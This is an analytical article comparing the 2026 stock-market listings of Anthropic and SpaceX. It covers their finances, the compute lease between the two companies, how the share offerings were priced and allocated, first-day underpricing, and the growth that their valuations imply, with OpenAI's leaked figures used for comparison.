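Anthropic raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. If an investor lends $10 billion on a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares triple in value, Anthropic owes the investor shares worth $30 billion. Under the accounting the company used, the extra $20 billion counts as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in early 2026, so it recorded a $72.4 billion loss on its notes. Agreements to sell notes to Google and Amazon added another $8.8 billion. Operating income excludes these losses, so Anthropic could report an operating profit for one quarter and still have one of the larger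 net losses a company has ever reported for the half-year.

The loss reflects a real transfer between owners, because the noteholders get those shares and everyone else then owns a smaller part of the company. But it doesn't show whether Claude makes money.

The cost of compute is the best evidence on that question. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from ten times revenue in 2023. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in those six months, far more than in 2023, but its revenue now covered the cost.

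On 30 June Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than nine-tenths of the $141.1 billion it has raised since its founding. It sold shares because of the compute it had committed to buy, not because it was running out of money. The company stated that its future spending on compute could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and its contract with SpaceX alone could use up most of the $131.7 billion.

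Anthropic also warned investors that its revenue growth would slow. Revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, which no company can keep up for long, and growth was already slowing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had risen 144% from the first. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, so it can easily fall if they use it less or find something cheaper. The top five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. The October prospectus gave no forecast for the fourth quarter or for 2027.

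After an earlier operating profit, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It had warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable. Share-based pay probably explains a good part of the swing. Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes such pay, was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The costs excluded from that measure therefore came to about $3.1 billion in the quarter, compared with $2.3 billion in the whole first half. Paying employees in shares dilutes other shareholders' stakes, but it doesn't use cash that could be spent on compute.

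### What has leaked about OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its only available figures are those leaked to the press. Anthropic's figures leaked before it filed them, so comparing the two helps show how reliable such leaks are. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected press reports of $4.8 billion in revenue for the first quarter and a forecast of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second. The filed revenue for the first quarter was about $4.7 billion, and the second quarter beat both forecasts. A leaked revenue figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter was also within 1% of the filed figure. Leaked revenue for OpenAI is therefore probably about right too, but leaked profits and losses need more care because the company chooses what to count.

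OpenAI's revenue was almost $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, when Anthropic overtook it for the first time. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion. Dina cites Bloomberg's sources, who credited new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. Greg Brockman said revenue from business customers had doubled in the quarter and now made up more than half of the total. This growth takes OpenAI into the market where Anthropic had been strongest.

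OpenAI's losses also grew, though more slowly than its revenue. According to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50. The adjusted figure excludes stock compensation, which had risen to $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the same newspaper. Including stock compensation, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

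Here are the three companies for the same quarter, with pay in shares counted as a cost for all of them:

| Third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.6 billion | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 87% | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating income | $2.8 billion | –$0.6 billion | About –$13.5 billion |
| As a share of revenue | 19% | –3% | About –135% |
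| Where the figures come from | Filed, unaudited | Filed, unaudited | Leaked |

The table slightly overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's because the two companies count some cloud sales differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep a cut. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would count $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI would count only the remaining $80 as revenue. The gap between their revenues may therefore be smaller than it looks, but the gap between their losses is unaffected because both methods give the same profit.

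Annualised revenue, the figure AI companies most like to quote, is even harder to interpret. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, but four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. Both numbers can be right, because the higher one scales up the latest and best month. Still, the measure leaves room for confusion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Anthropic's annualised figure was closer to its quarterly results. It was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and its filed revenue for the second quarter works out at about $46 billion a year.

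OpenAI expects to burn $600 billion by 2030. Burn means cash going out, so it is only roughly comparable to an operating loss. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI's adjusted loss would be about $44 billion a year. Burning $600 billion between mid-2026 and 2030 would mean roughly $130 billion to $170 billion a year, more than the record $122 billion round raised. The forecast therefore implies that for several years OpenAI's spending will exceed its revenue by much more than it does now.

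In December 2025 The Economist put OpenAI's expected burn before profitability at another $115 billion, with the same target year of 2030. If both reports measured the same thing, the expected cost of reaching profitability grew fivefold in five months. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI found more opportunities worth paying for or had badly underestimated its costs. A prospectus would help settle this because it would contain audited accounts and a list of OpenAI's commitments.

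### Anthropic as SpaceX's tenant

In May 2026, Anthropic signed a compute contract with SpaceX covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online.

That works out at about $3,850 a month for each chip, including its share of the power, storage and networking. The total over the full term is about $44 billion, plus the reduced fees for the first two months. The $15 billion a year was 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 and nearly five times the revenue of its AI segment, which had been losing money because it had bought so many chips.

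However, the contract was never certain to run its full term. After the first three months, either side could end it with 90 days' notice, so the deal could have ended by November 2026. On 28 May, Musk described it on X as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). This is plausible because SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that the arrangement let it take the capacity back for its own projects if needed, and it was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II at the time. SpaceX also cited the 90-day exit when the SEC's staff asked whether it should have filed the agreements themselves.

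In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from cloud agreements signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's agreement alone would be worth three times that if it ran to 2029. SpaceX probably counted only the part that customers couldn't cancel, which suggests that little of the money was guaranteed.

By autumn the companies had replaced these terms with larger ones. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had committed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. The monthly payments come to about $37 billion a year, which is two and a half times the original price and nearly as much as the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June.

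Anthropic can still leave on 90 days' notice, but it has to wait longer before giving it. There are now two agreements, and Anthropic can give notice from January 2027 on one and from March 2027 on the other, so it could be out of both by the end of May 2027. In that case it would owe less than $19 billion for the period from December, so the $120.5 billion is the maximum. An investor who counts the full amount as SpaceX's future revenue is assuming that Anthropic will stay in Memphis for three years.

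The payments already make up a large share of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's filings refer only to a "Customer B", which supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic. The report relies on one unnamed person but is consistent with the other evidence. The third-quarter share is about $5.0 billion, more than the $3.75 billion due under the original contract, which would make sense if the deal had already grown. It is about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue and roughly twice what the US government, SpaceX's main customer for years, seems to have paid.

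Anthropic's rent is also more than SpaceX's operating income for the quarter. The chips would have depreciated even if nobody had rented them, so without Anthropic or another customer, SpaceX would very probably have made an operating loss instead of its first operating profit as a public company.

The same $5.0 billion equaled about 30% of Anthropic's revenue, and it went to the owner of a rival laboratory, who can spend it on a rival model. Turning down the deal would probably have been worse for Anthropic, because its revenue depends on how much people use Claude, and it can't serve customers without chips. Musk had more chips than Grok could use. If the extra capacity brings in more than it costs, Anthropic gains even though the deal strengthens a competitor. Anthropic must have expected to gain when it more than doubled its commitment.

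Anthropic and SpaceX have both tried to depend less on each other. Anthropic has contracts with Google, Amazon and smaller firms that rent out compute, such as Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX signed Google as a second large compute customer in June. Musk argues that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out chips because it also earns money from Starlink and rockets. He predicted mass failures among the more than 200 others, saying that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without another source of revenue. Starlink does give SpaceX other revenue, but it is hard to see how it would cover capital spending of $35 billion or more a quarter if a customer paying $3.1 billion a month gave notice.

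Google has invested in both SpaceX and Anthropic, sells compute to Anthropic and rents compute from SpaceX. Because the companies are so closely linked, investors who bought shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic to spread their risk are less diversified than they might think. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would lose revenue first and could then hand back the chips, leaving SpaceX with the data centres and the debt.

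## How SpaceX and Anthropic sold their shares

SpaceX and Anthropic hired largely the same banks, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading both sales. SpaceX named a single price at the start and kept to it, while Anthropic started with a price range, then sold more shares than it had planned at a price above that range.

### SpaceX names one price

A company usually begins its roadshow with a price range because it doesn't know what investors will pay. A fund might want 2 million shares at $70 but only 1 million at $78. The banks collect these orders in an order book to estimate how many shares they could sell at each price.

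SpaceX gave a single expected price instead of a price range. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of its prospectus, the company offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, so investors only had to decide how many they wanted.

At $135 each, the shares come to $75 less than $75 billion, so SpaceX seems to have settled on the amount and the price first, then divided one by the other to get the number of shares. IPO buyers paid 28% more than SpaceX itself had paid for the same class of shares. Between the end of March and 11 May, it bought back a small number of Class A shares at an average of $105.32, which implies a value of about $1.3 trillion for the whole company, the same as in the February merger with xAI.

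SpaceX kept the option to change its $135 price, which Fortune (2026) described as fixed. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), which covered small investors in the European Union, set a maximum of $162, 20% higher. SpaceX could also have added shares to the American part of the sale by amending its filing.

Demand would probably have supported either change. An early report put orders at twice the number of shares for sale, and by the day of pricing they were nearly four times that number, according to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*. That would be almost $300 billion. Real demand was probably lower, because investors who expect to receive a quarter of their order have a reason to ask for four times what they want. The banks also couldn't tell from orders at a single price how many buyers would have dropped out at $150 or $160.

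SpaceX still priced the shares at $135 on 11 June. Reuters (2026) wrote that Musk had upended a handful of financial traditions in the process. Naming one price instead of a range lets small investors know from the start what they will pay, and the company avoids the bad publicity of pricing at the bottom of a range. But it also commits the company to that price, at least in investors' minds, before it has seen any orders.

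### Anthropic raises its price and sells more shares

Anthropic followed the usual method. At the start of its roadshow on 10 November, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. Eight days later it set the price at $83.

At that price, 825 million shares bring in $68.5 billion, but news reports gave the total as $81.3 billion. The over-allotment option in the original terms doesn't account for the difference, because its 123.75 million shares would have brought the total to only $78.7 billion.

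Instead, Anthropic had enlarged the main sale. On 18 November it announced that it was selling 980 million shares, 155 million more than planned. At $83 each, they came to $81.3 billion. The banks' option grew to 147 million shares, which kept it at 15% of the sale. The banks used all of it, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. American rules allow a late increase like this through a short additional registration for the extra shares, which takes effect immediately.

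All of the extra shares were new ones from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), the existing owners who sold were the seven co-founders, who sold 23.6 million shares, as in the original terms. At $83 those shares were worth almost $2 billion, or an average of $280 million per founder. SpaceX sold only new shares, so none of the IPO money went to Musk or other early owners.

The changes to Anthropic's terms are the best public evidence of how strong demand was. At $74 a share, the middle of the original range, the sale would have raised $61.1 billion. Anthropic raised a third more than that by selling 19% more shares at a 12% higher price. Selling more shares usually requires a lower price, so investors must have ordered far more shares at the top of the range than Anthropic had to sell.

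That is stronger evidence than what people close to a sale tell reporters, because the banks risked their own money on it. In an American IPO, the banks normally buy the shares from the company and sell them on to investors. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each agreed to buy 200.9 million Anthropic shares, worth about $16.7 billion at the offer price of $83. If they had misjudged demand, they could have been left with shares they couldn't sell at that price.

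Sam Altman also told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). He may well have been right, but he was also planning to sell shares of his own company, OpenAI, in 2027.

### Who got the shares

The banks that allocate the shares don't have to treat all orders alike. They usually favour large funds that they expect to hold the shares for a long time. Small investors often get little or nothing, but both companies promised to give them more.

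Before SpaceX's sale, press reports suggested that it would reserve up to 30% of the shares for small investors. That would have been about $22.5 billion of stock, more than almost any company had ever raised in an entire IPO. But the front page of the prospectus doesn't mention this reserve, and CNBC reported on the day of pricing that small investors were getting less than expected, so the 30% was probably an early goal.

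SpaceX made its shares unusually easy to apply for. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), an announcement from a law firm that worked on the sale, describes the offering as the first American IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Investors in the European Union could together receive at most 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the main sale.

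Anthropic later held public offerings in the same places. Its reserve for small investors was nominally smaller than the one reported for SpaceX. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) put it at up to 20% of the shares, and Anthropic wrote in its final prospectus only that small investors, in America and abroad, had received less than 20%. A 20% share would have been worth $16.3 billion. The American brokers that sold to small investors included Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood and SoFi. Anthropic warned applicants that nobody was guaranteed shares.

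SpaceX also set aside 5% of the shares, about 27.8 million worth $3.75 billion at the offer price, for certain employees and people its executives chose. Such reserves are common, but Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026) notes that the buyers often have to accept a lock-up. SpaceX's buyers didn't, so they could buy at $135 on Thursday and sell on Friday. If they bought the full reserve, their shares had gained about $720 million in value by the end of the first day.

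SpaceX reserved new shares for chosen buyers at the offer price. Anthropic did not, but it let employees and some other insiders sell up to 315 million of the shares they already owned, at the market price, from the first day of trading.

### The first day of trading

SpaceX's shares first traded at $150, 11% above the offer price. They closed at about $161, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). That was 19% above the offer price and within about a dollar of the $162 maximum SpaceX had given European investors.

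Anthropic's shares, by contrast, fell for most of their first day of trading, 19 November. They opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, were at about $107 by midday, and closed at $97.17, still 17% above the offer price.

Investors who bought at the offer price therefore had similar results with both companies, but those who had to wait for trading to begin did not. Buyers at SpaceX's opening price were up about 7% by the close, while buyers at Anthropic's were down 13%. Many small investors probably bought on the exchange, since most of those who wanted shares got few or none in the IPO.

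Part of Anthropic's fall came from the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange, was up more than 1% after Anthropic's first trade. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) credited the listing with lifting the index. By the close it was down 2.3%. Stan reports that the main American indexes ended the day at seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI.

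But the index swung by just over three percentage points, which is small next to the share's 13% fall. The opening price was probably too high. It was even higher than the price in grey markets, where traders bet on a share's price before it lists, which had implied a gain of 27%. When a new share first trades, many people want to buy and few have any to sell. As the day went on, investors who had received shares at $83 could sell at a profit, and so could Anthropic's employees.

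The rise above the offer price also determined what happened to the over-allotment option, called a greenshoe after the first company to use one. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) calls it a standard feature of most American listings. The option lets banks sell more shares than they have. Anthropic's banks had 980 million shares but sold investors 1.127 billion, so they owed 147 million.

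Because the price rose to around $97, the banks used their option to buy those 147 million shares from Anthropic. Buying them on the exchange would have lost the banks about $14 a share. If the price had dropped below $83, they could have bought the shares on the exchange for less than they had charged. That would have supported the price and made the banks a profit. SpaceX's banks also used their option in June. Each company raised an extra 15% because its shares had done well.

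### Which IPO was larger

News reports gave so many totals for each sale that comparing the two IPOs takes some care. These are the figures at the offer price, before the banks' fees:

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the main sale | 555.6 million | 980 million |
| Raised in the main sale | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Shares including the option | 638.9 million | 1,127 million |
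| Raised including the option | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Part that went to the company | $86.2 billion | $91.6 billion |

Anthropic's IPO was 8.5% larger than SpaceX's with or without the option, since both options were exactly 15% of the main sale. Its lead falls to about 6% when counting only the money that went to the company, because that excludes the proceeds from the founders' shares.

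The $86.2 billion figure for SpaceX is slightly higher than the $85.7 billion in most reports. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave $85.7 billion as the company's gross proceeds, meaning the total before fees. But 638.9 million shares at $135 come to $86.2 billion, and SpaceX's prospectus had given $85.7 billion as the amount the company would have left after fees and expenses. The press release very probably should have said "net" instead of "gross". Anthropic's $93.5 billion is a gross figure, so comparing it with $85.7 billion overstates Anthropic's lead by about half a billion dollars.

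Higher totals for Anthropic include its $26.0 billion private sale, which took place on the same day as the IPO but wasn't part of it. Constantin's figure of $107.3 billion adds the private sale to the main sale. Anthropic gave a combined total of $119.5 billion after the banks had used their option. Google and Nvidia each bought about $10 billion of the privately sold shares, which carry no votes and were not open to the public. Anthropic holds the record even without the private sale.

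SpaceX still holds the record for the most valuable company at the time of its IPO, at $1.77 trillion, or $135 a share. Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares after its sale, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion makes the gap between the two companies look smaller than it was, because it includes about 5 billion shares that didn't exist yet, such as those Anthropic had promised to employees. Counting only existing shares, the IPO covered about 8% of Anthropic, compared with 5% of SpaceX.

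SpaceX's own count includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, worth about $176 billion at the offer price, that Musk keeps only if the company meets certain targets. For 1 billion of them, one target is a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

### The money that went to the buyers

Economists call a share underpriced when it closes its first day above the offer price, because the company sold it for less than the market was willing to pay. Anthropic's buyers paid $83 for shares that closed at $97.17, a gain of $14.17 each, or $13.9 billion on the 980 million shares in the main sale. Anthropic and its founders would have received that money if they had sold at the closing price, with about $335 million going to the founders.

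Here is the same sum for both companies:

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| First close | About $161 | $97.17 |
| Gain per share | About $26 | $14.17 |
| Gain on the main sale | $14.4 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Gain including the option | $16.6 billion | $16.0 billion |

The lower rows include the option shares because investors bought those at the offer price too. Anthropic's seven private buyers made another $4.4 billion on paper, though they can't resell their shares as freely.

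These sums are much larger than the fees companies openly pay their banks. SpaceX paid $0.90 a share, or $500 million in all, according to *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), an orthogonal.info blog post on the final prospectus. The banks charged nothing on the option shares. Underpricing in the main sale cost SpaceX almost 29 times as much as the fee.

The comparison looks quite different at the opening trade, when SpaceX's buyers were ahead by $8.3 billion and Anthropic's by $27.9 billion. The close is the fairer measure because far more shares have changed hands by then, but it probably still overstates what the companies lost. A closing price is what buyers paid for the last few shares that traded that day. Anthropic was selling 980 million shares at once, and some of the investors who were happy to pay $83 would have refused to pay $97.17.

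Neither gain was unusual in percentage terms. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who tracks American IPOs, puts the average first-day gain since 1980 at about 19%. The dollar amounts are enormous because the share sales were so large. Economists have several explanations for why companies accept underpricing.

One explanation is that companies discount their shares to get information from investors. A fund manager who thinks Anthropic is worth $100 a share has no reason to tell the banks, because they would then raise the price. In 1989 the economists Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt argued that banks therefore reward investors who reveal strong demand by giving them plenty of discounted shares. The offer price should then rise when orders are strong, but not to the full amount investors would pay, so IPOs priced above their range should also jump the most on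 the first day. In 1993 Kathleen Weiss Hanley found this pattern in American IPOs.

Anthropic's IPO fits this pattern well, as it priced its shares $5 above the range and they opened 34% above that price. SpaceX's doesn't, because the company announced its price before it collected any orders and didn't change it afterwards. It therefore gave investors a discount without using the information in their orders.

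Another explanation, which Kevin Rock set out in 1986, is that companies have to underprice their shares on average, or investors who know less than the professionals will stop applying. Suppose one of these investors orders 100 shares at $10 in each of two IPOs. Professionals also want the first one, so she gets only 20 shares, which rise to $13 and earn her $60. They avoid the second, so she gets all 100 shares, which fall to $9 and lose her $100. The two IPOs rose by 10% on average, but she lost $40 overall. Rock's argument is relevant to SpaceX and Anthropic because both wanted billions of dollars from small investors. If CNBC was right about SpaceX, small investors got fewer shares than they had hoped for in an IPO that went up, as Rock described.

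In a less flattering account, the banks are to blame. They choose who receives the cheap shares, and the funds that receive them also pay the banks for other services, such as trading. The banks' fee gives them little reason to set a higher price. SpaceX's fee was 0.67% of the main sale. If SpaceX had sold its shares at $161, it would have raised $14.4 billion more, of which the more than 20 banks would have shared less than $100 million. Outsiders can't easily test this account because only the banks and the companies know who received what.

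Companies also set a low price to protect themselves if the market falls. They have to choose the price the evening before trading starts, without knowing what the market will do. If Anthropic had charged $100, which would have looked cheap at the opening, its buyers would have lost money by the close. Shareholders who lose money after an IPO are more likely to sue over errors in the prospectus and less likely to buy when the company next sells shares. Given their planned spending, SpaceX and Anthropic may well both have to raise money from investors again.

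The existing shareholders may not have minded the underpricing much, because each company sold such a small part of itself that they lost little compared with what they kept. Underpricing cost SpaceX $14.4 billion, about 0.7% of its value at the first close, and Anthropic $13.9 billion, about 1%. Musk owned far more of SpaceX than the company sold in its IPO, so he gained much more from the first day's rise in his own shares than he lost from SpaceX selling new ones cheaply.

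## What the share prices assume about future revenue

SpaceX's offer price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue. Buyers were paying mostly for revenue they expected the company to earn later.

### Price-to-sales multiples

The price-to-sales multiple is a company's market value divided by its annual revenue. Investors usually prefer to compare price with profit, but that doesn't work for companies that lose money. IPO researcher Jay Ritter says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Top IPO Expert* (2026) that this is why price to sales is his main metric for SpaceX and the AI companies. He also says investors were judging SpaceX "not on the past, but what could be".

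In May the Financial Times calculated that SpaceX, at the $1.75 trillion valuation its bankers wanted, would trade at 91 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. Nvidia, the most expensive of the big technology companies on this measure, traded at 21 times. Nvidia is also very profitable, which a multiple of revenue doesn't reflect. At 21 times revenue, a company that keeps half its revenue as profit trades at 42 times profit, while one that keeps a tenth trades at 210 times profit.

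A fast-growing company looks more expensive on trailing revenue, which includes months when it was much smaller, than on annualised revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion annualised, so a value of $1.5 trillion is 22 times sales. Nvidia's multiple is similar but is based on trailing revenue, so the two are not directly comparable.

These multiples use the IPO price for SpaceX and Anthropic and the last private valuation for OpenAI. Invezz's *Fears and frenzy mount as SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic prepare* reports the OpenAI revenue used here, $13.1 billion for 2025.

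| Multiple of | SpaceX at $1.77 trillion | Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | Anthropic at $1.1 trillion | OpenAI at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | 95 | More than 140 | More than 100 | 65 |
| Revenue in the year to September 2026 | About 55 | 39 to 45 | 29 to 33 | 30 to 33 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 30 | 22 | 16 | 21 |

Some of these figures are estimates. They assume that Anthropic and OpenAI earned less revenue in each quarter of late 2025 than in the first quarter of 2026, and that SpaceX earned about $5 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

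Anthropic has the highest valuation of the three as a multiple of 2025 revenue, but its multiple of annualised revenue is well below SpaceX's and about the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic grew so fast that its 2025 revenue is a poor guide to the company investors bought into in November.

Anthropic has two columns because the $1.5 trillion figure includes shares it has promised but not yet issued, while the $1.1 trillion figure leaves them out. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* describes the same gap at the lower roadshow prices. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with SpaceX, whose $1.77 trillion also leaves such shares out, and the higher one is fairer for OpenAI because private valuations normally include them.

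OpenAI looks cheap partly because its valuation is old. Investors valued the company at $852 billion early in 2026, when its revenue was around $25 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation, already reduced, is $1.25 trillion. That would be 31 times annualised third-quarter revenue, slightly more than SpaceX's multiple.

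These numbers also go out of date quickly. In August, some of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion, which Dina put at 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue. The same valuation is 29 times revenue based on third-quarter figures.

### Working backwards from the price

A multiple doesn't tell an investor how much growth would justify it. One way to find out is to choose the return an investor wants and calculate the revenue that would deliver it. The assumptions here are illustrative, not a forecast:

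- The investor wants 10% a year for ten years.
- After ten years the company is worth 25 times its annual profit.
- It keeps 25% of its revenue as profit.
- It issues no new shares and pays no dividends.

For an investor who buys Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation to earn 10% a year for ten years, the company would have to be worth $3.9 trillion at the end, about 2.59 times as much. At 25 times annual profit, that valuation requires $156 billion of profit, or about $620 billion of revenue at a 25% margin. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow from $68 billion by about 25% a year for a decade to reach that level.

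For comparison, Berkshire Hathaway, one of the few American companies with a similar market value, had revenue of more than $350 billion last year.

At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, SpaceX needs about $726 billion of revenue in year ten. That requires growth of about 44% a year from the $19.2 billion of trailing revenue it had when it listed, or about 29% a year from its annualised third-quarter revenue of $58 billion. The 29% is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's 25%, which also starts from an annualised figure. OpenAI, at $852 billion, needs about $354 billion, or growth of 24% a year from its annualised revenue of $40 billion.

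The profit margin makes a big difference. Even Anthropic's adjusted margin was only 15% in the third quarter. Here is what each company would need at different margins, with everything else unchanged:

| Profit margin in year ten | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,210 billion (35% a year) | $1,038 billion (31%) | $589 billion (31%) |
| 25% | $726 billion (29%) | $622 billion (25%) | $354 billion (24%) |
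| 40% | $454 billion (23%) | $389 billion (19%) | $221 billion (19%) |

At a 15% margin instead of 25%, Anthropic would need over $400 billion more in revenue, about six times its current annual revenue.

The least realistic assumption is that the companies issue no new shares, and it understates the revenue needed most for OpenAI. If OpenAI covered its expected cash burn of $600 billion by selling shares at its last valuation, it would have 70% more shares and would need about $600 billion of revenue in year ten instead of $354 billion. It would sell fewer shares if it got a higher price or borrowed some of the money.

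*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) instead started from a price of $2 trillion and calculated the buyer's return. It assumed that after next year, Anthropic's revenue would grow at the pace of Alphabet's best ten years. The return depended almost entirely on next year's revenue. If that revenue came in near $82 billion, which is where the third quarter's slowdown would lead, the buyer would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% paid by a US Treasury bond. If it reached $193 billion, the lowest figure that any of Anthropic's measured growth rates implied, the buyer would earn between 11.4% and 13.9% a year.

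Investors who paid the IPO price did better, because starting at $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion adds about three percentage points to the annual return. By 3 December, later buyers were paying about $122 a share, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX had the highest multiple when it listed. To justify it to investors, the company estimated in its prospectus that its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was $28.5 trillion. It called this market the largest "in human history". Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) points out that the estimate is only slightly smaller than the gross domestic product of the United States, even though SpaceX left out China and Russia.

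SpaceX puts its market opportunity at $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion is AI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that software for businesses accounts for the vast majority of the AI figure. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Reveals $28.5 Trillion Opportunity* (2026) lists the rest as $870 billion for Starlink broadband, $740 billion for Starlink's mobile service and $370 billion for space. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

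The $726 billion from the reverse calculation is about 37% of the $2 trillion that SpaceX assigns to the businesses it is known for. To justify its price without AI, the company would have to win more than a third of what it estimates the world spends on those services. The price looks more modest against the full $28.5 trillion, of which $726 billion is only 2.5%.

SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses had $15.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Even at a generous 21 times revenue, which is Nvidia's multiple, they would be worth about $326 billion. The rest of SpaceX's valuation, more than $1.4 trillion, depends on the AI business and on growth that hasn't happened yet.

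Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, raised a more practical objection, the cost of serving such a large market. The newsletter assumed that SpaceX won a defensible share of each of the estimate's seven parts and calculated the capital required at the industry's usual rates. The total was several times the IPO money and SpaceX's disclosed commitments combined, so SpaceX would probably have to sell more shares or borrow heavily.

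### The case for the prices

The companies' growth is the best argument for their prices. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) acknowledged that a $1 trillion Anthropic looks like a bubble at first sight, but noted that its revenue was more than doubling every quarter. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. At that quarterly pace, Anthropic's revenue would still reach $620 billion a year in about eighteen months, whereas the reverse calculation allows ten years. Growth could therefore slow much further and still meet the 25% a year that the calculation requires.

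However, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two-thirds between the second quarter and the third. If it kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, and a $1.5 trillion valuation would be far too high. A single quarter, good or bad, is weak evidence for either that extreme assumption or a decade of growth. Armstrong (2026) read the prospectus for *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* and was impressed by the business, but also struck by how much had to go right.

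Supporters also argue that AI companies of this quality are scarce. An investor in all three told the Financial Times that the public had spent years trying to get exposure to AI indirectly, especially through chip makers such as Nvidia, and would want to own the laboratories directly once it could. This is probably true and helps explain the strong demand. But scarcity only raises the price people will pay for a given amount of revenue, and it fades as more AI companies list and insiders become free to sell.

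Some evidence suggests that a small supply of shares pushes up prices for a while. *Mind the expectation gap* (Currency, 2026) reports that when companies floated 10% or less of their shares, the price rose by 32.4% on average on the first day, compared with 7.6% when they floated more than 40%. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold less than 10%.

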